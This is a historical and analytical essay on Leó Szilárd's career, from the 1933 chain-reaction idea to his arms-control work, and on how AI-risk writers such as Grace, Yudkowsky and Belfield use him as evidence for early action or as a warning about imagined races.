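# Leó Szilárd as a model and a cautionary tale in writing about AI risk

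## What Szilárd did, from 1933 to 1964

Leó Szilárd (1898–1964) was a Hungarian-born physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. He worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bombs. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using them on Japan without warning, and he spent much of the rest of his life working on arms control.

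People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often cite Szilárd, but they disagree about what he is an example of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a long study of him by the researcher Katja Grace. MIRI's announcement of the study, *New report* (2015), said the usual story was worth checking because in it Szilárd predicted a disruptive technology years in advance and successfully acted to reduce the risk. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, presents Szilárd to AI researchers as a warning. His essay *Are you really in a race?* says that Szilárd and his colleagues wrongly believed they were racing Hitler to the bomb, and that their work mainly made nuclear weapons arrive sooner. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, read Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to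 find out why Szilárd and others kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity, and found their reasons "eerily similar" to those AI developers give now.

### Berlin and London, 1933

Szilárd was teaching at the University of Berlin when Hitler took office in January 1933. In his *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow and a co-editor put together from tapes he made around 1960, he describes keeping two packed suitcases in his room at the faculty club. His friend Michael Polanyi, a chemist, thought civilised Germans would not stand for anything really rough. Szilárd expected no resistance, because the Germans he knew kept asking what good it would do for them to oppose anything. He took an empty train to Vienna around 1 April. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and Nazi officials stopped it at the frontier and interrogated everyone on board. He concluded that a person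 doesn't need to be much cleverer than other people, only a day earlier.

He went from Vienna to London, where he helped William Beveridge, director of the London School of Economics, start the Academic Assistance Council, which found posts for refugee scholars. By September the work could continue without him, and he was thinking of moving into biology.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. According to the summary in *Nature*, he warned people who looked to the atom for power that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". Szilárd read about the speech in a newspaper, and it set him pondering. The year before, he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913. In the novel, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry comes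 to run on atomic energy, and a world war in 1956 destroys the major cities with atomic bombs. The book impressed him greatly, but he says he took it for fiction and did not consider whether such things could happen.

Then, at a traffic light on Southampton Row, he thought of a way they could. Belfield and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile of Szilárd both date this to 12 September, the day after the speech, which is probably too exact. Szilárd gave no day, and his biographer William Lanouette, in a 2014 interview with the museum, said Szilárd walked around Bloomsbury for a week or two first. All the versions seem to go back to Szilárd's own memory.

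### Neutrons, fission and doubling

The nucleus at the centre of an atom consists of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. A nucleus repels an approaching proton but not a neutron, so even a slow neutron can enter and disrupt it. Physicists had known of the neutron only since 1932. Szilárd's idea was that if some element split on absorbing one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, the resulting four neutrons could split four, and so on. This process, in which each reaction triggers more than one further reaction on average, is a chain reaction. He also saw that the lump of material had to be large enough, since in a small one too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus. The smallest amount that will keep the reaction going is called the critical mass.

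He did not know which element would work. The answer came in December 1938, when the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium broke into much lighter elements when bombarded with neutrons. This splitting of a heavy nucleus by a neutron, called fission, releases an enormous amount of energy for the weight of material involved, but a single nucleus weighs almost nothing. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the gap between one split nucleus and a useful quantity at more than 20 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than a hundred billion billion.

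Doubling closes that gap quickly. A kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. Suppose one nucleus splits and each fission causes two more. After ten doublings about a thousand nuclei are splitting at once, and after twenty, about a million. After eighty, 2⁸⁰ nuclei are splitting, or 1.2 × 10²⁴. Including all the earlier generations, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei, or 0.94 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb split somewhat less than a kilogram. With fast neutrons each generation takes around ten billionths of a second, so the whole sequence takes less than a millionth of a second, and half of the energy comes from the final doubling.

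The reaction grows as long as each fission causes more than one new fission on average. If that average is *k*, one fission leads on average to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten fissions, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the reaction still fissions the same kilogram, but it needs about 565 generations instead of the 80 needed when *k* is 2. A small difference in how many neutrons each fission releases, or in how many are lost, can therefore determine whether a bomb is possible, which is why physicists in early 1939 were so keen to count them.

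Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons so that they cause more fission. In a memorandum for Roosevelt in August 1939, Szilárd explained that a fast neutron loses energy to the atoms of a light element much as a billiard ball loses speed when it hits another.

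An atomic bomb has to work with fast neutrons. As Ord explains, a chain reaction that relies on slow neutrons would heat the uranium and push it apart before much of it had split. Szilárd wrote in his memorandum that it was an open question whether a fast-neutron reaction was possible.

### From the patent to the Chicago reactor

In March 1934 Szilárd began filing British patent applications on the chain reaction, and he later assigned the crucial one to the Admiralty to keep it secret. He wanted to test all 92 known elements one by one. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the £2,000 Szilárd asked for but failed. Szilárd's first candidate, beryllium, did not work. He moved to the United States in January 1938, and later that year his experiments ruled out indium as well. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make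 the process work.

Hahn made his discovery that same month. Szilárd heard about it in January from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton, and on 26 January he sent the Admiralty a telegram cancelling his withdrawal. A week later he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists in Britain, France and America keep any results on a uranium chain reaction among themselves. This was an early step in a secrecy campaign that lasted into 1940. On 3 March, at Columbia University in New York, he and Walter Zinn tested whether splitting uranium gives off neutrons, using a gram of radium rented with $2,000 that Szilárd had borrowed from a friend. Within an afternoon they saw that it does. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who had also come to Columbia, found the same thing with a different experiment.

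By July Szilárd's calculations had made uranium with graphite as a moderator look very promising. He and Wigner began to worry that Germany would get the uranium ore in the Belgian Congo, so they drove out to Long Island to ask Einstein to warn the Belgians. Einstein had not heard before that a chain reaction might be possible. The plan changed when Alexander Sachs, an economist with connections in the White House, told Szilárd he would personally deliver a letter from Einstein to Roosevelt. Szilárd drafted a short version and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one.

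The letter is dated 2 August 1939 (full text in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Einstein-Szilard Letter*). It told Roosevelt that it now seemed almost certain a chain reaction in uranium could be achieved soon, that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable "though much less certain", and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. It suggested that he appoint someone he trusted to keep the government in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and speed up the experiments with private money and the help of industrial laboratories.

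Some later summaries considerably overstate what the letter requested. Belfield's timeline, for example, describes it as advocating a Manhattan Project, but the letter doesn't propose a programme to build a bomb. Szilárd recalled that his group had planned to ask for the government's blessing and then raise the money from foundations.

Sachs had not yet delivered the letter when Germany invaded Poland on 1 September. According to the US National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, he handed it over on 11 October. In his reply to Einstein, dated 19 October and reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, Roosevelt mentioned a board he had convened to look into uranium. This small advisory body, the Uranium Committee, met Szilárd, Wigner and their colleague Edward Teller on 21 October.

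In February 1942 Szilárd became chief physicist of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the cover name for the part of the American bomb project that worked on the chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team there ran the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, using uranium and graphite. Szilárd shook Fermi's hand and, as Belfield quotes him, said the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind".

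### The petition and after

Szilárd went on working, and his views in these years were not entirely consistent. In January 1944 he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who headed American war research, calling for rigid control of all uranium deposits, by force if necessary. He added in the letter, quoted in Istvan Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, that such control would hardly be politically possible unless bombs had "actually been used in this war" and the public had understood what they could do.

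In the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Szilárd began to question the project's purpose. He wrote a memorandum to warn Roosevelt of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt died on 12 April before it reached him. James Byrnes, soon to be President Truman's secretary of state, read it and was unmoved. In July Szilárd wrote the petition to Truman. About 70 scientists signed it, but it never reached the president. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

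That autumn he helped block a War Department bill on the control of atomic energy, and in 1946 he finally moved into biology. Hargittai writes that when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Szilárd warned of a race for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and held that America should not fall behind in it.

The historian Barton Bernstein gives the fullest account of Szilárd's last years. *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) describes how he helped promote the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought scientists from East and West together to discuss nuclear weapons. On 5 October 1960 Szilárd left the New York hospital where he was a cancer patient and spent two hours with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev. Their topics included a telephone hot line between Moscow and Washington. Szilárd also gave Khrushchev a razor and promised to keep him supplied with blades for as long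 as there was no war. A lecture tour begun at Harvard in November 1961 led to the Council for a Livable World, a lobby that channels donations to congressional candidates who favour arms control. Szilárd died of a heart attack in La Jolla, California, on 30 May 1964.

### Two ways to judge him, and three readings

Someone who insures a house for forty years and never has a fire has wasted the premiums ex post, that is, judging by how things turned out. Buying the insurance was still sensible ex ante, given what the person knew, or could have found out, when making the decision.

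Arguments about Szilárd easily confuse whether he acted reasonably on what he knew with whether his actions turned out well. In August 1939 he knew that German chemists had discovered fission and that Germany was holding on to its uranium. He could not know that Hitler would decide against an atomic programme, a decision Belfield dates to June 1942. So the letter to Roosevelt might have been reasonable to send and still have done harm. Similarly, a prediction that came true may have been a lucky guess. What was reasonable to believe about Germany in 1939 might also not have been reasonable by 1944, and someone who keeps acting on an old belief is responsible for not checking it again.

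Szilárd himself made his case before anyone knew whether a chain reaction in uranium would work. Early in 1939 Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilárd thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would work and take every precaution.

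People now draw three lessons for AI from this history. On the foresight reading, Szilárd shows that a person can predict a danger years ahead and usefully act on the prediction. On the backfire reading, Belfield takes him as proof that a warning about a rival can speed up the technology the warner fears. On the dissent reading, his career shows what scientists can and cannot achieve by objecting once a project is under way. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of how Szilárd and other Manhattan Project scientists failed to influence the decisions about the bomb, including whether to use it.

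## The reading as foresight: a scientist who saw the danger early and acted

For most of the 2010s, people who worried about AI risk heard that they were too early. The dangerous technology did not exist, leading researchers mostly weren't concerned, and it was hard to say what would help. Szilárd's case is a good reply, because all of this was also true of the atomic bomb in 1934. The argument has four premises: he foresaw a danger unlike any before it, the experts dismissed it, he prepared anyway, and his preparation later helped.

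Szilárd's prediction is the easiest part of this reading to defend. In amendments to his patent dated 28 June and 4 July 1934, he described a chain reaction carried by uncharged particles about as heavy as a proton. He also described a critical mass, the potential for explosives, and a tamper, which is a heavy casing that holds the material together and reflects neutrons back into it. In February 1936 he wrote to the Admiralty about bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", which turned out to be about right.

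The experts did dismiss it. Rutherford talked of moonshine, the War Office turned down the secret patent before the Admiralty took it, and other physicists showed little interest for at least five years. They had a decent reason, since Szilárd's scheme needed a nuclear reaction that nobody had observed. The historian Alex Wellerstein made this point to Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, and said the physicists weren't fools or unimaginative. That arguably makes the precedent more useful to people who worry about AI, because experts' lack of concern isn't very reassuring if sensible experts can have good reasons for ignoring something that then happens within twelve years.

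Wellerstein doubted that the patent did much to interest the authorities, but he thought it kept Szilárd interested, and so left him better placed than anyone when the news of fission came. Szilárd knew at once that he had to count the neutrons. This gained him very little time on the physics, because Fermi and Joliot-Curie were soon counting neutrons too. His five years of thinking made more difference to how he dealt with other people. He wrote to Joliot-Curie about keeping results private a month before his own experiment showed there was anything to keep private. Someone who had met the idea only a week earlier would have been unlikely to do that.

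Szilárd was later glad that he hadn't begun his search in Britain, because success might have given Germany the bomb before Britain or America. This is awkward for anyone who argues that more people should have listened to him in 1934, since it was perhaps fortunate that nobody funded his early preparation.

Many people outside AI tell the story with the same admiration. Scientific American's *Why the world needs more Leo Szilards* praises him for filing the patent before anyone had any idea which element would work, and for the networking that got Fermi's reactor the very pure graphite it needed. *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (Glaser, 2025), an American Physical Society lecture named after Szilárd, included a section on early warnings.

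### Rutherford, Fermi and the missing fire alarm

In 2013, Szilárd appeared in the online forums where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, as one of a long line of scientists who had worried about the uses of their work. The line included Leonardo da Vinci, who kept his submarine designs to himself, and Lewis Fry Richardson, who gave up meteorology when the military wanted his work on gas mixing for poison gas. It ended with computer scientists such as Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to correct them. These examples were meant to encourage researchers to think about consequences, and readers had to judge for themselves which of the scientists had achieved anything. Szilárd was included as an example of conscience, which is a weaker claim than saying his foresight worked.

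The stronger claim usually starts from the experts who were wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has used the story of Rutherford and Szilárd to answer colleagues who think human-level AI is impossible or very far off. In his telling, Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power, and Szilárd thought of the chain reaction less than a day later. That interval depends on the doubtful date of 12 September, but Russell's point would be nearly as strong if the gap were two weeks. The episode doesn't show a technology arriving as fast as the idea for it, since Szilárd spent the next five years without an element that would work.

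As The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains, Rutherford had split atoms with alpha particles, and Szilárd substituted the newly discovered neutron. Nuclei repel alpha particles, just as they repel protons, so "moonshine" was a fair judgment of Rutherford's method. His mistake was to assume that future methods would face the same difficulty.

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, used mistakes of this kind to answer people who wanted to wait for a sign that AGI was near before starting work on safety. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which a room slowly filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky explained this as fear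 of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He thought there would never be such an alarm for AGI, only evidence that people could dispute until the end.

One of Yudkowsky's main examples was Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Another was Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Yudkowsky's point was that a researcher who can't yet see how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years off or two, and makes the same forecast in both cases.

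If experts often say "not soon" even when a technology is near, their saying so is only weak evidence that it is far off. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that a technology is near. Suppose also that experts always say it is far off when it is, and say so 80 per cent of the time when it is near. Hearing them say it should then lower the estimate only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or about 8 per cent. The argument depends on whether the 80 per cent is realistic, and a few famous blunders can't settle that, because nobody has counted the experts who saw a breakthrough coming and said so.

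Fermi is a less convincing example of a mistaken expert than he looks. The 90 per cent seems to be what remained after the 10 per cent chance he gave when Rabi pressed him, and things with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. A long estimate just before the event isn't necessarily a mistake either. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the one comes up. Fermi also changed his mind quickly, and by March he was looking for the neutrons himself. Rabi's reply is the part of the story that supports the foresight reading, because it is an argument for acting on small chances and would hold even if every expert forecast were excellent.

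Yudkowsky's argument is also in some tension with the claim that Szilárd shows dangers are predictable. If people at the front of a field can't tell whether a development is two years away or fifty, Szilárd presumably couldn't either. The two fit together only if his forecast was conditional. He could say what would follow if a suitable reaction existed, but he seems not to have said when anyone would find it. Yudkowsky allowed for forecasts of what a development will lead to whenever it comes. But someone with only a conditional forecast doesn't know whether to start now or in twenty years.

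### What the sceptics doubted

Even a correct early warning makes little difference if the people in charge would have dealt with the problem anyway. In 2013, people around MIRI were asking whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine". *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on this question put together with help from two MIRI interns, gives its compiler's answer as "probably not". It presents the opinions as a starting point, not as strong evidence either way.

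For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Jonah Sinick compared past problems with the future invention of AGI and found most of them a poor match. Smallpox had been around for millennia before anyone set out to eradicate it, and the losses from climate change would fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, so politicians had less personal reason to act. He thought the 2008 financial crisis gave a small reason for concern, since people in power failed to prevent it even though they lost by it. He also looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of all-out nuclear war would count against elites, because they had every personal incentive to avoid one. The list of cases to study next included nuclear proliferation and recombinant DNA.

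Other people doubted the value of starting early. In an October 2013 conversation summarized by MIRI (2014), Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that many of the hardest problems would be best solved later, with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that development might go faster than anyone would like, and that by the time the tools were good enough there might be no time left to use them. Neither could settle this by reasoning about AI alone, which is a good reason to look at people who had tried to act early on something else.

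### Katja Grace checks the story

The list of things to look for came from a sceptic. Grace talked to Alexander Berger, also of GiveWell, about what made preparations for AI risk seem unpromising to him. As Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, explained, she chose six features from that conversation, which arguably make an effort especially unlikely to succeed:

- Novelty: the danger is relatively unlike earlier problems.
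- Low scientific concern: highly credentialed scientists are not very worried.
- Complex prediction: the reasoning is more complicated than, for example, the basic physics of climate change.
- Specific solution: the response is useful mainly if the danger is real, unlike basic research, which is worth having anyway.
- Low feedback: people get one attempt, with few signs along the way of whether it is working.
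- Early action: work begins fifteen years or more before the predicted event.

If successful efforts almost never have these features, that is bad news for AI safety. Grace therefore looked for a successful past effort that had them. She asked separately whether the prediction was correct, whether it was reasonable given what people knew, whether the plan was good in expectation, whether it actually helped, and whether it would have helped if the danger had been as expected. Someone can pass some of these tests and fail others, which the usual story about Szilárd tends to hide.

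Grace first applied the list to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining the DNA of different organisms. The case did not match very well. The scientists who called for a pause in 1974 were among the most eminent in molecular biology, whereas Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led the action on AI risk. The dangers that worried the biologists, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer, were relatively immediate. When MIRI released the study, it reported that these dangers had turned out to be effectively nonexistent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time.

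Her study of Szilárd followed in October 2015 and runs to 72 pages. It draws on primary and secondary sources and on two interviews, one of them the conversation with Wellerstein, from April 2014. MIRI published five basic conclusions and added that they "have not been separately vetted", so they are one researcher's findings and not a settled verdict:

1. Szilárd made several important predictions that came true, among them that a chain reaction was possible and that nuclear bombs could play a critical role in the conflict with Germany.
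2. He may have meant the secret patent to keep the technology hidden, or to bring it to the military's attention. It did neither.
3. His later secrecy efforts worked better. He caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results, until Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper on the neutrons from fission, and that paper led several powers to start weapons programmes.
4. Taken together, his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much, since the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.
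5. He and Einstein did alert Roosevelt, and the Uranium Committee was the result, but it does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

The prediction in the usual story held up much better than the action. Grace credits Szilárd with slowing Germany only "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways things might have gone when he acted. Her five conclusions give little support to using him as proof that early action works, judged by what actually happened.

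### Scoring the patent, the secrecy campaign and the letter

AI Impacts, a research project to which Grace's case studies contributed, later collected past efforts that fit the six features in *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). Three of the four entries are things Szilárd did, and the other is Wells's novel *The World Set Free*. AI Impacts calls the patent a "reasonably good example" and the novel only a moderately good one, mainly because people write novels for many reasons besides averting a disaster.

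AI Impacts goes through the patent in some detail and then carries most of its verdicts over to the secrecy campaign and the letter, because the problem was the same. This seems too generous. The bomb was the same danger in 1939 as in 1934, but after the discovery of fission physicists no longer had to imagine an unknown reaction. Szilárd had allies by then, and he got answers to his letters. With this taken into account, the three actions score roughly as follows:

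| Feature | Secret patent, 1934–36 | Secrecy campaign, 1939–40 | The 1939 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low scientific concern | Yes: few physicists were interested for five years | Partly: Fermi had doubts, but many physicists agreed to hold back results | Partly: Wigner and Einstein helped with it |
| Complex prediction | Yes: nobody knew of a suitable reaction | Less so: fission was known, and physicists could count the neutrons | Less so, for the same reason |
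| Specific solution | Mostly, though it might have attracted money for research | Yes: its main use was to slow research abroad | Weakly: it asked for support for research |
| Low feedback | Mostly: two offices answered, but nothing tested the idea | Partly: Szilárd could see who agreed and what the journals printed | Partly: the committee met within weeks of delivery |
| Fifteen years ahead | Possibly: the bomb came after eleven | Probably not: the bomb came after five or six | No: the bomb came after six |

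The criterion in the last row concerns when people expected the event, not when it happened. AI Impacts thinks Szilárd may well have expected the bomb to take fifteen years or more when he filed the patent, which is possible, though he left no clear forecast. It considers it less likely, but still plausible, that he expected this during the secrecy campaign. That is harder to believe, because in 1939 he was trying to keep results from Germany with a war about to start, and a weapon expected in 1954 would hardly have called for such a hurry.

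Of Szilárd's actions, the patent most resembles early AI safety work as Berger described it, and by Grace's account it failed at both of the things he might have wanted from it. His secrecy campaign did better, but by then the danger was fairly concrete, other physicists could be persuaded, and he could tell within weeks whether they had been. So the nearest precedent for working fifteen years ahead is a failure, and the partial success is a precedent for moving quickly once the evidence arrives. An admirer could answer that Szilárd moved quickly in 1939 because he had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and Wellerstein's remark about the patent keeping him interested supports this. But in that case the early work was useful for its effect on Szilárd's own thinking, which he might have got without filing a patent.

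### Why there are so few cases

All four entries in the AI Impacts collection concern nuclear weapons, and three of them concern one man. Part of the reason is that few efforts would meet all six conditions. If a third of all efforts against risks met each condition, and the conditions were unrelated, only one in 729 would meet all six. But experts are more likely to ignore a novel danger, so the conditions are related and the true share is probably higher, though still small.

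AI Impacts points out that successes may be scarce because people rarely try to head off a danger of this kind, or because they try often and fail. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for someone who knows nothing else, puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. That is 20 per cent after three failures and about 0.3 per cent after 300. A sceptic who points to the lack of precedents therefore needs to show that there were many attempts, and AI Impacts didn't claim to know how many there had been.

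Attempts missing from the historical record are a problem for Szilárd's admirers too. Historians study him because the bomb worked. Someone who spent the 1930s taking out secret patents on a weapon that turned out to be impossible would have left them little to write about, and there may have been many such people. Successes can also go unrecorded, because a danger that someone averts early enough is hard to tell from one that never existed. Szilárd's case does rule out the strong claim that nobody can identify a new danger of this kind ten years ahead while the leading experts are unmoved, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that people who think they are doing this are usually wrong or achieve nothing.

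## The reading as backfire: a scientist who joined a race that was not being run

A person who acts early on a danger can also make it worse. Haydn Belfield thinks Szilárd did this, and his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* is the main statement of the backfire reading. He wrote it for a general audience, especially machine-learning researchers who know little history. Most of his material comes from two books, Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), a memoir by the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg.

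Belfield holds up the Manhattan Project scientists as a warning, but he also calls them heroes. He asks why Szilárd, who was so wary of the bomb, pushed for one and helped build it. Following Ellsberg, he answers that Szilárd and his colleagues believed they were racing Hitler. German chemists had split uranium first, and there seemed to be no reason Germany would lose that lead.

In Belfield's view, the scientists were wrong to think they were in a race, because Germany decided against a crash programme, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious one during the war. The Americans therefore had no German bomb to deter. The scientists mainly made nuclear weapons arrive sooner, perhaps by a decade, by asking for the project and then working on it.

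That decade depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. Belfield assumes that the United States would not have launched a "sprint", his word for a crash programme that takes about 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year, without so many scientists arguing for one and volunteering. He thinks that much money would have been harder to justify after the war. The Soviet Union caught up within four years, but only because its spies had taken so much from the Americans. A bomb built in the mid-1950s would have come after Stalin's death in March 1953, and Belfield wonders whether the great powers might then have agreed to control it. His argument concerns the scientists' combined effort, and Szilárd's own share may be small, since Grace found that the committee set up after the 1939 letter did not cause the later acceleration.

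One reader asked Belfield whether America and Germany had in fact been in a race until 1942. He replied that they had to some extent, but that it was not an intense race or a sprint. The reader answered, "I suppose sprints start out as jogs", which is a fair point as well as a joke. Spending crosses the threshold for a sprint only once the sprint is well under way, and a physicist in 1940 who knew of a small German project could not tell whether it would grow.

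### The missile gap

Belfield pairs Szilárd with Ellsberg, who as a schoolboy in 1944 had written an essay against nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s Ellsberg was at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force, working on how to deter a Soviet nuclear attack.

The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) successfully in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. An American ICBM test had failed in June, and an American satellite launch failed in December. In November a panel of experts told the government, in the Gaither Report, that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA were forecasting several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow.

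These numbers alarmed people because the United States relied on bombers to strike back. A surprise attack with a few hundred missiles could have destroyed most of them. The Soviet Union could then have started a nuclear war without much fear of retaliation, or used the threat of one to force concessions. So experts at RAND and elsewhere argued for a rapid build-up of American missiles and worked on it.

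By Ellsberg's figures, a new intelligence estimate in June 1961 put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Four missiles were too few for a disarming attack. Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviet Union could have built many more in the years since it first tested one, the only period when doing so might have given it a decisive advantage. Its failure to try undermined his belief that it was bent on world conquest as Hitler had been. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

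Belfield thinks the scare brought ICBMs forward by around five years. He also suspects that the way the Americans announced the truth did some harm. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, signalled in a speech that Washington knew there was no missile gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin only four days earlier, so the speech looked like a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded, and Belfield thinks the episode may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis the following year.

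The two mistakes had different causes. The physicists heard little from Germany and assumed the worst, whereas Khrushchev encouraged the Americans to overestimate him. A rival's silence and its boasts are therefore both unreliable evidence about its AI programme.

### Seventy-hour weeks at RAND

Belfield quotes Ellsberg at length on life at RAND and asks people involved in AI research or AI safety whether any of it sounds familiar. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. The building's lights stayed on all night because researchers kept their own hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. When he offered an opinion in his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg was delighted to find people who argued like that. He and Alain Enthoven, the two youngest members of the department, did not join the generous pension plan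 because neither expected to live long enough to collect. The pay was excellent, but Ellsberg said he would gladly have worked there for nothing.

Belfield has heard people in AI risk circles say the same things about pensions and working for free. He also recognises the high starting salaries, the shortage of women, and the feeling of knowing about a danger the rest of the world has missed.

People facing a real emergency would also work late and neglect their pensions, so the resemblance doesn't show that the AI risk community is mistaken. It does show that intelligence and hard argument gave the analysts at RAND little protection against error. Ellsberg later described himself and his colleagues as working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem". They disagreed fiercely, but they all started from the same secret estimates. They also thought they understood the danger better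 than the generals, Congress or even the president, which presumably left few outsiders whose doubts they would have taken seriously.

### What Belfield asks of AI researchers

Belfield fears that people who work on AI safety will one day become convinced of an "AGI gap", meaning that a reckless or hostile rival has more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. They would then campaign for a sprint of their own, which at 0.4 per cent of American GDP would have cost about $84 billion a year when he wrote. If the rival was not sprinting, they would have sped up the technology they feared before anyone had made it safe. He thinks the most likely version is an American project motivated by fear of a Chinese one. A commenter added that the rival need not be hostile, because someone who thinks the main danger is an accident may feel obliged to race against anybody.

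Belfield's main advice is that researchers should be "highly confident" that a rival has started a sprint before they support or join one. The signs might include leading scientists who suddenly stop publishing, the location and use of large numbers of chips, or government spending. He wanted more people to work on ways of detecting these signs.

This seems to conflict with Rabi's reply to Fermi that a 10 per cent chance is not remote if we may die of it. Suppose sprinting does one unit of harm, letting a sprinting rival win does five, and there is a 30 per cent chance the rival is sprinting. Holding back then does 1.5 units of harm on average, so it is better to sprint, even though the rival probably isn't. But anyone who could first find out whether the rival was sprinting would sprint only when necessary, and the average harm would fall from 1 to 0.3. So checking is valuable even for people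 who would be right to race without it.

Demanding high confidence is stricter. In this example, a sprint is worthwhile whenever the chance of a rival sprint is above one in five, the harm of sprinting divided by the harm of losing. The threshold approaches certainty only if sprinting is nearly as bad as losing. That is plausible for someone who thinks a hastily built AGI could kill everyone, whoever builds it, but much less so for a physicist in 1940 imagining Hitler with an atomic bomb.

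Belfield also tells researchers to be careful about secrecy, which he thinks helped sustain both myths. The Army and the Navy doubted the missile gap, but their doubts had no effect, and officials classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had to conceal his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project. People with security clearances are afraid of losing them, and Ellsberg thought secrets also have a glamour, because they make people feel they know what is really going on. An AI researcher who took Belfield's advice would be very reluctant to join a secret project based on evidence that nobody was willing to show. Belfield accepts that some secrecy is justified, and he approved of AI developers releasing their models in stages to check for misuse.

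Following both pieces of advice at once is hard. Ellsberg needed a clearance to see the estimate that disproved the missile gap. A researcher who avoids classified work won't see the misleading estimates, but may also be among the last to learn that the rival has stopped.

Finally, Belfield wants scientists not to give up their power too easily. He thinks an AGI sprint might not start unless leading AI scientists argued for it, and could not succeed without their work. He says AI researchers' opposition to working on lethal autonomous weapons, for example, has meaningfully slowed the United States.

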